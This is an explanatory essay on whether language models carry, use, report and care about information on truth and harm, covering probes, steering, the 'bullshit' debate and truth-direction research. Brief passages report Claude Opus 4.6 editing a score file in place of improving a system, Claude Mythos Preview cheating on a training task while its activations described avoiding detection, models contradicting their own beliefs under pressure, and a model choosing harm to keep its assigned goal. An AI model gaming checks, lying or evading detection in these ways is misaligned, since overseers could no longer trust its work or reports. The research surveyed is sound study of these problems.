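# Can language models recognise falsehood and harm, and what follows if they cannot

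## What it would take to recognise a falsehood or a harm

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to act as assistants. They produce false sentences as fluently as true ones, and researchers disagree about whether anything inside a model distinguishes them. Researchers also disagree about whether models recognise harm. A model that refuses a dangerous request may recognise the danger, or it may only have learned to refuse requests of that kind.

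Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, tends to reply "BMW" when someone asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus and the right answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to this question from the model, which included "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses". They also trained a simple classifier on the numbers that the model computes internally while it reads a question and a candidate answer. It ranked "Volvo Buses" first, "Volvo" second and every wrong answer below them.

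Whether the model knew that "BMW" was false depends on what "know" means. Something in the model favoured the right answer, which is a reason to say it knew. But it almost never gave a right answer, and asking it directly doesn't help much. When Gekhman and colleagues had it check the candidates one at a time, it put a probability of 0.98 on "True" for both Volvo Buses and BMW Group. Separating the several meanings of "know" takes a little background on how the models work.

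### How a model arrives at an answer

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers by moving information from earlier tokens to later ones and doing further computation. The numbers at each layer are called the model's activations, or hidden states in some papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 activations per token at each of them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic (the company that makes Claude), describes how activations change across the layers. At the first layer, a token's activations encode little more than which token it is. By the last layer, one matrix multiplication turns them into a score for every possible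 next token.

Those scores become probabilities. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives an example: after the prompt "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The pick is often partly random, so the same question can get many different answers.

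The model gets its abilities in two stages. In pretraining, it predicts the next token over an enormous amount of text, and after each prediction an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, for example by having people rate its answers and adjusting the parameters to make the kinds of answers they rated highly more likely.

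Neither stage rewards truth as such. Herrmann and Levinstein think some sceptics are wrong to infer that a language model can't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. A system's goal doesn't determine how the system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans still came to track the truth, at least on some subjects. This reply seems right, but it shows only that a model could track truth as a means to predicting text. Whether any model does so is an empirical question, and much of the evidence comes from activations.

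### Probes, AUROC and steering

The usual instrument is a linear probe: a small classifier that takes activations as input and outputs a probability that a statement is true. It never sees the statement itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train their probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", each with a label of true or false. They record the activations at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. The probe is

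p = sigmoid(w · (h − mean))

where h is the list of activations for one statement and mean is the average of those lists over the training statements. The list w holds one weight for each activation, and the training procedure chooses the weights that best separate true from false. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Sigmoid is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number z into the range between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is an arrow in the space of activations, and this arrow is the truth direction. The further a statement lies along it, the more confidently the probe classes the statement as true.

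Suppose a model had only two activations, with a mean of (1, 2), and the probe's weights were (2, −1). A statement with activations (2, 1) differs from the mean by (1, −1). The weighted sum is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3, and sigmoid(3) is about 0.95, so the probe classes the statement as true. A statement with activations (0.5, 2.5) differs from the mean by (−0.5, 0.5), which gives a weighted sum of −1.5 and a probability of about 0.18, so the probe classes it as false. A real probe does the same sum over thousands of activations.

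Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40, and two false ones scores of 0.50 and 0.18. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the probe almost always scores the false statement higher. When Poulis and colleagues applied probes trained on plain sentences to negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), the AUROC fell to about 0 for probes from some early layers.

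AUROC measures only ranking. The probe in the Volvo case ranked all the candidates correctly, but it gave the right answer, "Volvo Buses", a probability of just 0.465. A threshold of 0.5 would have rejected it along with the wrong answers.

A probe might learn facts during its own training instead of reading them from the model. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the people and things in the training questions out of the test questions.

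Even a perfect AUROC doesn't show whether the model uses the information. To test that, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. One method, called steering, adds a direction to the activations as the model runs. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which researchers swapped one internal pattern for another. They gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude completes with 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but a pattern for it appears partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6, which shows that Claude was using the spider pattern to produce its answer.

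### Four abilities that "knowing" runs together

Neuroscientists have had this problem for longer. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it. The signal that leaves the retina carries information about what object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process it much further before that information is in a usable format. A successful linear probe shows that information is present in a convenient format, but it can't show that the system uses it.

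Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes a similar point with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets and about the ink the printer had in stock. Someone who navigates by the map exploits only the information about the streets. Someone who only mops up spilled milk with it exploits neither kind of information.

Two further abilities matter for a system that talks and acts: reporting a falsehood or harm it has registered, and giving it weight against competing considerations. The second ability can be called caring, as long as the word implies nothing about feelings.

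| Ability | Truth | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carrying | Activations differ between true and false statements | Activations differ between harmful and harmless requests or actions |
| Using | The difference affects which answer comes out | The difference affects whether the model complies or acts |
| Reporting | Asked whether a statement is true, the model answers correctly | Asked whether something would do harm, the model answers correctly |
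| Caring | Falsity counts against a sentence even when a user or a goal favours it | Harm counts against an action even when a user or a goal favours it |

In the Volvo answer, the model carried information without using it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, deliberately built a model that uses information without reporting it. They trained it to write replies that fit a female user and to deny, when asked, that it knew the user's gender. This proves that a model can use information without reporting it, but doesn't show how common that is.

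A model can also use one piece of information while reporting another, even if nobody trained it to conceal anything. Anthropic gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Something other than the swapped pattern guided the writing, which is a reason to be careful with a model's reports about itself, including its stated confidence.

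*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) was designed to measure reporting without caring. It put each model in a situation where a falsehood would be convenient, such as writing a press statement, and separately asked it the same factual question neutrally. GPT-4o contradicted its own neutral answer in 44.5% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Those models are old now, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. The more lasting result is probably that, across 27 models, those with more training compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Knowing more facts did not make models more inclined to state them.

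### The same four abilities for harm

"Harmful" can describe the words of a request or the result of answering it, a complication that truth lacks. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) gives every request two labels, one for risk in the wording and background and one for risk in the outcome. "How do I kill a Python process?" sounds alarming but is harmless to answer, while a politely worded question can be harmful to answer. The paper's term for relying on the wording and neglecting the outcome is consequence-blindness. A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests may therefore be detecting vocabulary, unless the researchers have included requests where the two labels disagree.

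Zhao and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, show that a model can carry information about harm without using it. They found one direction in the activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. Internally, some harmful requests that a model accepted were still grouped with the harmful ones, and some requests that it refused were grouped with the harmless ones. The more convincing evidence comes from a steering test, in which they took harmless requests and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though that direction produces refusals in response to a plain request.

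A clean example of a model using information without reporting it is harder to find for harm than for falsehood. The best candidate comes from Anthropic's description of a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the score file instead of the system. An internal pattern for "manipulation" was active while it wrote the false values, and one for "realistic" was active as it decided on the edit. The "realistic" pattern suggests that information about the deception helped shape the false values, but an active pattern alone establishes only that the model carried that information. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while a tool that translates activations into text produced descriptions of how to avoid detection. The tool sometimes invents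 details, so its output is weaker evidence than a swap experiment would be.

Caring about harm is a matter of degree. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) asked the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct which of two harms was more severe, over many pairs. A single scale of severity, running from short delays up to 100 deaths, matched the model's preference in 98% of the pairs. They then had the model choose between doing something harmful to keep its assigned goal and refusing, which meant losing the goal. More severe harms made the model more likely to refuse, and more important goals made it more likely to do the harmful thing. The two effects roughly added up, so a sufficiently important goal could outweigh the severity of the harm.

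*The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that steering a 32-billion-parameter model along a "pain" direction made it choose harmful options over harmless ones, while its score on factual questions hardly changed (138 correct out of 200, against 137 without steering). Those questions tested general knowledge, so the result doesn't settle whether the model still classed the harmful options as harmful.

### Errors and lies

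A model lies when it outputs a falsehood that it represents as false, so that someone will believe it. If it represents the falsehood as true, it has made an error. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a linesman who does his best but wrongly flags a player offside. He has been honest, although his signal was untrue. Ren and colleagues likewise distinguish lies from hallucinations, which are plausible false statements that models present as fact.

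It is difficult to find out what a model represents as true. Ren and colleagues take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive. By that standard "BMW" looks like an error, because nobody was pressing Gemma to deceive and it usually answered "BMW". Someone who trusts the probe will say that the model represented "Volvo Buses" as the better answer and output something else. That meets half of the definition of a lie, but there is no sign of the other half, an intention to mislead. Whether "BMW" counts as an error therefore depends on whether one looks for the belief in the model's answers or in its internal signals, and philosophers have proposed criteria for when an internal signal counts as a belief.

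Kim and Torr (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, classify wrong answers without looking inside the model. They call a wrong answer a semantic illusion if some rewording of the question gets the right answer, and a confabulation if no rewording does and the model never expresses uncertainty. If no rewording works but the model does express uncertainty, they put the answer in a separate category. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per question, so we can't tell from their results which category the Volvo answer belongs in.

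The four main views on truth in language models each explain Gemma's answer, "BMW", differently. If models are indifferent to truth, Gemma produced "BMW" because it was the likelier text. If models represent truth internally, the right answer was in the activations but didn't reach the output. If the internal signal is recall rather than belief, the probe detected a trace of stored associations between Volvo, buses and the B58, which doesn't amount to belief. If models guess because guessing is rewarded, the question is why Gemma named a company instead of answering "I don't know".

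## The view that language models are indifferent to truth

On this view, whether an answer is true has no bearing on whether Gemma gives it. This applies to its false answer, "BMW", and would have applied equally to the true one, "Volvo Buses". Several philosophers use "bullshit" as a technical term for such output.

### Frankfurt's liar and bullshitter

The term comes from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which appeared in 1986 and became a book in 2005. Frankfurt pointed out that a liar has to attend to the truth. Someone who lies about where the money is needs a belief about where it is, and chooses words that lead people away from it. A bullshitter doesn't need a belief about the truth, because he "pays no attention to it at all" rather than rejecting its authority. A politician on a visit might say that the people make this town wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they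 do, because he wants to seem sincere. The remark could still be true.

Frankfurt wavers on whether indifference to truth is enough to make someone a bullshitter. In much of the essay it is, but in a passage that the linguistics blog Language Log quotes in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he adds that the bullshitter must be trying to deceive people about what he is up to ("his enterprise"). The politician meets this condition because he hides the fact that he isn't trying to inform anyone, but it is less clear whether a chatbot could.

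### The argument of Hicks, Humphries and Slater

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied Frankfurt's idea to chatbots in a paper also called *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They argue that because a model is trained to predict the next word of human writing, its aim, if it has one, is to produce text that a person could have written. People are right more often than chance, so a model that imitates their writing will be too. This doesn't mean the model aims to convey truths, since a good human bullshitter also mixes in plenty of facts.

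Hicks and colleagues define bullshit in general as indifference to truth, and they argue that ChatGPT shows this indifference whether or not it has intentions. If it has no intentions, it doesn't intend to say anything true. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers aimed at convincing text.

Humphries and two co-authors divide bullshit into hard and soft kinds, which Humphries distinguishes in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit* by "intentions or lack thereof". Hard bullshit involves an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, and soft bullshit does not. All three are sure that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, but they are more tentative about the hard kind. They argue that ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, and that it acquired this function through a process rather like selective breeding. Some philosophers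 think that functions acquired in this way are close to intentions. If they are right, ChatGPT intends to pass for someone with beliefs, and so to mislead people about what it is doing.

Hicks and colleagues also want people to stop saying "hallucination". People hallucinate when perception goes wrong, and a language model doesn't perceive anything. Hallucination is also a departure from the normal process, whereas a model produces true and false sentences by the same process of predicting tokens. *Humility and hallucinations* (2026), an opinion piece in the college newspaper The Bachelor, follows this reasoning and concludes that all of a model's output is bullshit, "even if most of it is in fact true". Hicks and colleagues also worry that people who think a model misperceives will try to fix its inputs, which may not help, and that companies can blame the model for errors that are the companies'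 responsibility. *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) goes further and rejects "bullshitting" and "confabulating" along with "hallucinating", arguing that none of these metaphors from human psychology helps anyone understand why chatbots get facts wrong.

Using the same process to produce true and false statements would show that a language model is indifferent to truth only if nothing in that process were sensitive to truth, which is the point in dispute. Human memory presumably works in much the same way when it is right and when it is wrong, and nobody concludes from this that people are indifferent to truth whenever they remember something.

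The argument by cases has a gap too. A pocket calculator has no intentions, but "2 + 2 = 4" on its screen isn't bullshit. Hicks and colleagues discuss a similar worry about rocks, which can't care about truth either. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful sentences and that its makers designed it to sound convincing. This seems a fair answer, but it means that the argument depends on ChatGPT's design and very little on its lack of intentions.

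Developers now also train models on mathematics and programming problems and reward answers that pass a check. This is much narrower than rewarding truth in general, but on those problems a convincing wrong answer gets no reward. The claim that truth is no part of the training aim was therefore more plausible for early versions of ChatGPT than for current models.

### Stronger claims about text prediction

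Some writers go beyond the question of what models aim at and deny that text prediction could make a model sensitive to truth at all. Bender and colleagues, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without any reference to meaning. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues more precisely that models have no internal representation of propositions (the things that can be true or false), so "truth and falsity cannot constrain generation" in the way that factual talk requires.

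The best-known statement of this view is probably by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who wrote that a model has "no notion of truth or falsehood". In Shanahan's examples, a model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring with "the Shire". To a human reader, the first is a fact about the world, the second is a line from a rhyme and the third is a fact about a novel. In all three cases, the model finds words that are likely to come next. Shanahan concluded that the model's internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of what it predicts.

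That conclusion doesn't follow from the example. The model produces the same kind of output for all three prompts, but the computation behind it could still differ between facts, rhymes and fiction. Someone would have to look inside the model to find out.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says that people misread the original article, which was about when the word "belief" is appropriate and wasn't meant to show that chatbots cannot have beliefs. In Shanahan's view, the word naturally applies to someone who can go and find things out. A person who wonders whether a pot is full of water can look inside, and a simple chatbot can't. Shanahan thinks the word fits better as a system gains vision, tools and eventually a body. Many current models can run code and search the web, and a model that runs a calculation and corrects its answer is, in a limited way, checking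 as the person does. By Shanahan's standard, "belief" is therefore more apt for these systems than for the chatbots of a few years ago.

### Fisher: models can bullshit but need not

Fisher, who replied to the Glasgow paper in the same journal in 2024, agrees that language models have great potential for bullshit but thinks that developers can stop them from producing it. Fisher first argues that even soft bullshit needs a speaker. Wind in the trees can make a "shhh" sound, and stones on a beach can form the word "hi" by chance. Neither is saying anything, so neither can be indifferent to whether what it says is true.

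Fisher therefore proposes a definition that mentions no speakers or attitudes. A system engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a factual question with a statement that it hasn't assessed for truth. Plain text prediction fits this definition. A system doesn't fit it if it checks its draft against outside sources, or if it passes a question about the distance between two cities to Wolfram Alpha, a program that can calculate the answer. This holds even if the answer is false or the sources are bad, just as a person who sincerely repeats what an unreliable newspaper says isn't bullshitting.

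Hicks and colleagues had considered the same software and drawn the opposite lesson. They cited tests from 2023 in which GPT-4 often went wrong even with Wolfram Alpha's help, and they argued that a model uses Wolfram Alpha's output only to make its text more convincing. The tests are too old to be good evidence about current systems. The argument is also a bit strange when applied to a system that reports Wolfram Alpha's result correctly, because its users get what they wanted whether or not anything in the system was concerned with truth.

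Fisher's example is weaker than the definition. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It described a garden party in the summer of 1992, with photographers present and a good-natured smile from Major. A month later, ChatGPT replied to the same prompt that there was no record of such an incident. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had started to check its answers. But OpenAI might just as well have trained it to respond sceptically to stories like this, without adding a checking step.

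Fisher doesn't settle what counts as assessing a statement. If only a separate checking step counts, a model that correctly recalls that Paris is the capital of France is bullshitting. If assessment can also happen inside the model's layers, before any word appears, plain text prediction might not be bullshitting. Routledge (2025) argues in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* that Fisher and other critics don't fully answer the Glasgow argument on its own terms. That seems right about Fisher, who mostly replaces the Glasgow definition with a new one.

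### Does bullshit need an agent?

Other critics think that the concept of bullshit doesn't apply to language models. In the magazine article *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter always has an ulterior motive, such as winning votes or passing a seminar. An actor rehearsing a script and someone singing a song are both indifferent to whether the words are true, but neither is bullshitting. Routledge thinks that chatbots have no ulterior motive, and that the concept loses its moral force without one.

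One reply is that the motive can belong to people. Hicks and colleagues say that a student who hands in a generated essay without caring whether it is right is the bullshitter. They also point out that advertisers produce what Frankfurt considered classic bullshit, although many of them expect nobody to believe it. The other reply is that even if a chatbot has no motives, it differs from an actor or singer because it answers questions. Someone who asks it for the dose of a medicine wants a true answer, and its reply looks like one.

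The most radical form of the objection from agency is that language models' outputs have no literal meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, "BMW" wasn't an answer at all, so it was neither bullshit nor a false answer. This is hard to reconcile with how people use chatbots, since a user who gets a wrong dose has a problem whichever theory of meaning is correct. Hicks and colleagues suggest that we can at least talk as though the outputs expressed claims, and for most purposes that seems to be enough.

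So the objection from agency is a good reason to be careful with the word, and perhaps to drop it. It is a much weaker objection to the underlying claim that the truth of a sentence has no influence on whether a model produces it, because that claim could be true of a system with no mind.

### Tracking truth for the sake of something else

Levinstein and Herrmann dispute the underlying claim. Besides the comparison with evolution, they give the example of an investor who cares only about her returns. She still has beliefs about companies, because she needs them to earn those returns. In decision theory, an ideal agent wants only to maximise utility (a number for how much it values each outcome), but it needs probabilities for what is true to choose well. By the same reasoning, a model trained only to predict text might track truth because that improves its predictions.

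Suppose a story contains the sentence "The train left at 9:40 and took 85 minutes, so it arrived at". The most likely continuation is 11:05, because most writers get such sums right. A model could not have memorised every combination of departure time and journey length, so it will predict better if it can calculate the answer. Routledge compares a model to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps people find north.

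Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that tracking truth is always useful. Researchers have built models of evolution in which accurate beliefs bring no advantage, and others in which it is better to have no beliefs at all. The same might be true of predicting text on some subjects. A model predicting posts on an astrology forum gains little from knowing the truth about the planets' influence and a lot from knowing what astrologers tend to write. Researchers therefore need to investigate case by case whether a model tracks truth, and on which subjects.

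This reply defeats the claim that a text predictor cannot be sensitive to truth, but I don't think it defeats the claim about aims. To predict both the astronomer and the astrologer on the forum, a model would do well to represent what is true and who is speaking. It would then write falsehoods whenever the speaker would, even though it represented the truth. Similarly, the investor needs accurate beliefs about a company but may have no interest in sharing them.

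### What would count against the view

The view combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that models have no information about truth, or none that could affect their output. The second is that models do not aim at truth, whatever information they have.

The claim about information is the easier one to test. It would be false if a feature inside a model separated true statements from false ones, including on subjects the researchers hadn't used to find it, and if changing that feature changed the model's answers. Researchers test the first condition with probes and the second with steering experiments.

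Conversations alone can suggest that a model is indifferent to truth without being ignorant of it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter put absurd questions to GPT-3, an early model, and concluded that it "has no idea that it has no idea about what it is saying". The later ChatGPT 3.5 was asked a similar question, about the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. It named a record holder, a year (1975) and a time of about 5 hours and 2 minutes. Asked next whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, it replied that this was impossible because of the distance and the depth of the water. The model had the relevant information but had still given the first answer. This looks more like indifference than ignorance, although one exchange with an old model is weak evidence for either.

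The claim about aims is harder to test, partly because no experiment on a model's answers could refute the version in which the model is indifferent to truth simply because it has no intentions. That version is also no guide to how reliable a model is. The explanation that a model "just produced the likely text" has a similar problem. Software picks every answer from the model's own probabilities, so the explanation is roughly true of every answer, right or wrong. We want to know whether the text was likely because people often write it, because the user would like it, or because the model registered it as true.

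A testable version of this view is that truth makes no difference when it conflicts with something else that training favours. A model that kept giving the correct answer when a popular myth was more common in text, or when the user plainly wanted to hear the myth, would be evidence against it. The evidence would be stronger if researchers altered the model's internal signal of truth and its answer changed to match. Ren and colleagues found that models contradicted their own neutral answers under pressure. This supports the claim that other influences often override truth, but it counts against the claim that models have no information about truth, since they had neutral answers to contradict.

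Proof that a model had lied would also count against the view, because a liar, in Frankfurt's sense, has to attend to the truth. Such proof is hard to get. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe. Confident falsehoods are weak evidence for the view, because a model that registers its own uncertainty may still guess if its training rewards guessing.

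If researchers find an internal signal of truth that affects what models write, *Language Without Propositions* will be wrong about how models work. The finding would be less of a problem for Hicks and colleagues, who already allow that ChatGPT may track truth "indirectly, and incidentally". They would still have to explain why a system whose answers depend on such a signal should count as indifferent to truth.

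## The view that language models represent truth internally

On this view, Gemma internally represented "BMW" as wrong even while producing it. At its strongest, the view makes three claims: models carry a signal that separates true statements from false ones, the signal generalises to subjects and kinds of sentence that researchers didn't use to find it, and it affects what models write. The early experiments mostly looked for the signal and checked whether it generalised. Researchers took longer to test whether models use it.

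### A search without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth signal without using the true-or-false labels that probes usually need. People can't label claims they are unable to check, and a model that learns to please human raters may learn to write falsehoods the raters miss.

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, starts from a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts out of it, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". Exactly one of them is true. The researchers run both texts through the model and record the activations. These differ for a dull reason as well, which is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, the researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the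 "No" texts. They then train a linear probe to make the following number as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

loss = (Y − (1 − N))² + min(Y, N)²

Y is the probability the probe assigns to the "Yes" text being true, and N is the same for the "No" text. The first term is zero when Y and N add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 for every text, so the second term penalises this by squaring the smaller of the two probabilities. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, while outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The method needs no labels because the formula doesn't include the right answer.

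The formula also can't determine which end of the resulting direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and reported the higher accuracy, so they did use a tiny amount of outside information.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested a probe that reads a model's activations and is trained without labels. The tests used six models and ten datasets, covering film reviews, news topics, common sense and general knowledge. Excluding one model that had already trained on most of the datasets, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy. Comparing the model's own probabilities for the two answers gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. GPT-J, the only one of the six that writes text from left to right as chatbots do, scored lowest of the five averaged models on the labelled probe (78.1%) and on its own answers (56.0%).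 The unlabelled probe scored 61.7% on GPT-J. These results suggest that the activations held much information about the right answers and that the unlabelled probe recovered only part of it.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether the probe stayed accurate when a model's answers were wrong. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to try to make the model imitate the mistakes. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA may have represented the right answers internally while imitating the mistakes, but correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop instead.

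These results support the claim that a signal is present and give some support to the claim that it generalises, since a probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets. They don't establish that the signal is truth. Whether most people would accept a statement also flips between the "Yes" text and the "No" text, so a probe could minimise the loss by tracking popular opinion instead. Burns has since worked on another method that needs no labels, and *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues) reports that it competes with training on human labels on a test of common misconceptions.

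### A classifier for unfamiliar topics

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, went back to training a classifier with labels. They compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, mostly from tables. For example, the row for hydrogen gave the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and a value from another row gave the false sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their classifier was a small neural network, which can combine activations in more complicated ways than a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so when the test topic was cities, facts specific to animals or companies would not help.

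The classifier's accuracy averaged 71% with OPT-6.7b, an early model from Meta, and 83% with Llama 2 7B, a later one, at the best of the five layers tested. For Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements, perhaps because its training data contained much more about cities. When asked directly, with a few worked examples, OPT was right about 54% of the time.

The classifier's truth estimates do not always follow how probable a sentence is as text. In one of a handful of examples that Azaria and Mitchell picked out, OPT assigned "The Earth is flat" almost 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", mainly because short, familiar sentences are more probable than long ones. The classifier gave the first sentence a 3% chance of being true and the second 62%.

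The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself, the kind that matters most for catching hallucinations. At the best layer it got 64% right, and 71% after the researchers used some of the sentences to choose a stricter threshold. The paper's title overstates the findings, because in most of the tests the model was reading sentences it hadn't written, and reading a false sentence isn't lying.

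Azaria and Mitchell have a good explanation of how a model could register a sentence as false and still have produced it. A model can't take back a token once it has written it, so it may register the error too late to prevent it. For example, "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural way to begin a sentence, but few true sentences start like that. GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest.

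The experiment supports the claim that a signal is present and carries over to new topics. It does not show whether the signal affects output, because the classifier read the activations without changing them. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that the classifier failed on sentences containing "not", which suggested that it might have learned something that merely tends to accompany truth.

### Separating truth from likelihood

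The most obvious alternative was that the models represent likelihood rather than truth, since true sentences are often likely ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built datasets in which the two diverge. For example, Llama 2 70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 among plain statements about what Spanish words mean, and −0.89 among the negated versions. They also collected 10,000 pieces of non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely.

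Probes trained to tell likely endings from unlikely ones did well on the plain statements about Spanish vocabulary, but worse than chance on datasets where likely sentences tended to be false. Probes trained on truth carried over much better. In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, a probe trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" scored above 95% on the plain Spanish statements. It is hard to see what a probe could learn from comparing numbers that would help with Spanish vocabulary, other than something close to truth. This is probably the best early evidence that the signal generalises, at least in the larger models. Probes on the 7-billion-parameter version carried over less well.

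Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models used the signal. To find where to intervene, they gave a model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked for a label, TRUE or FALSE. They copied in activations from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one position and one layer at a time, and recorded which copies moved the answer towards TRUE. Several effective positions were at the end of the statement and on its full stop, where the model has processed the whole statement.

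At those positions, they added a truth direction to the model's activations for false Spanish statements and subtracted it for true ones. They measured how much of the normal gap between true and false statements each change closed. A score of 0 means the change had no effect. A score of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labelled true ones, or labelled true statements FALSE as confidently as it normally labelled false ones. They compared directions from logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, with the difference in means, which is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

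| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City statements and their negations, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| City statements and their negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

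A direction learned from sentences about cities could almost reverse a model's classification of statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, considers this more specific evidence than any classification score that models use the signal. The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13-billion-parameter model one had roughly twice the effect of the other. A direction can therefore detect truth very well without being the one the model relies on.

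The bottom row of the table is a problem for the view, because a direction for likelihood closed more than half of the gap in three of the four tests. Marks and Tegmark say that they can't explain why it worked so well. All of these interventions used plain Spanish statements, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide, so they distinguish the two less well than the tests on negated sentences do. The models were also only labelling statements on request, which is different from choosing what to assert.

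### Why text prediction would produce such a signal

Levinstein and Herrmann argued only that a text predictor might benefit from tracking truth. Azaria and Mitchell suggested one way it could. For example, after "The sun orbits the Earth", the next sentence may well say that this is an old misconception. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) makes the idea more precise by proposing that true statements tend to appear beside other true statements, and false ones beside other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

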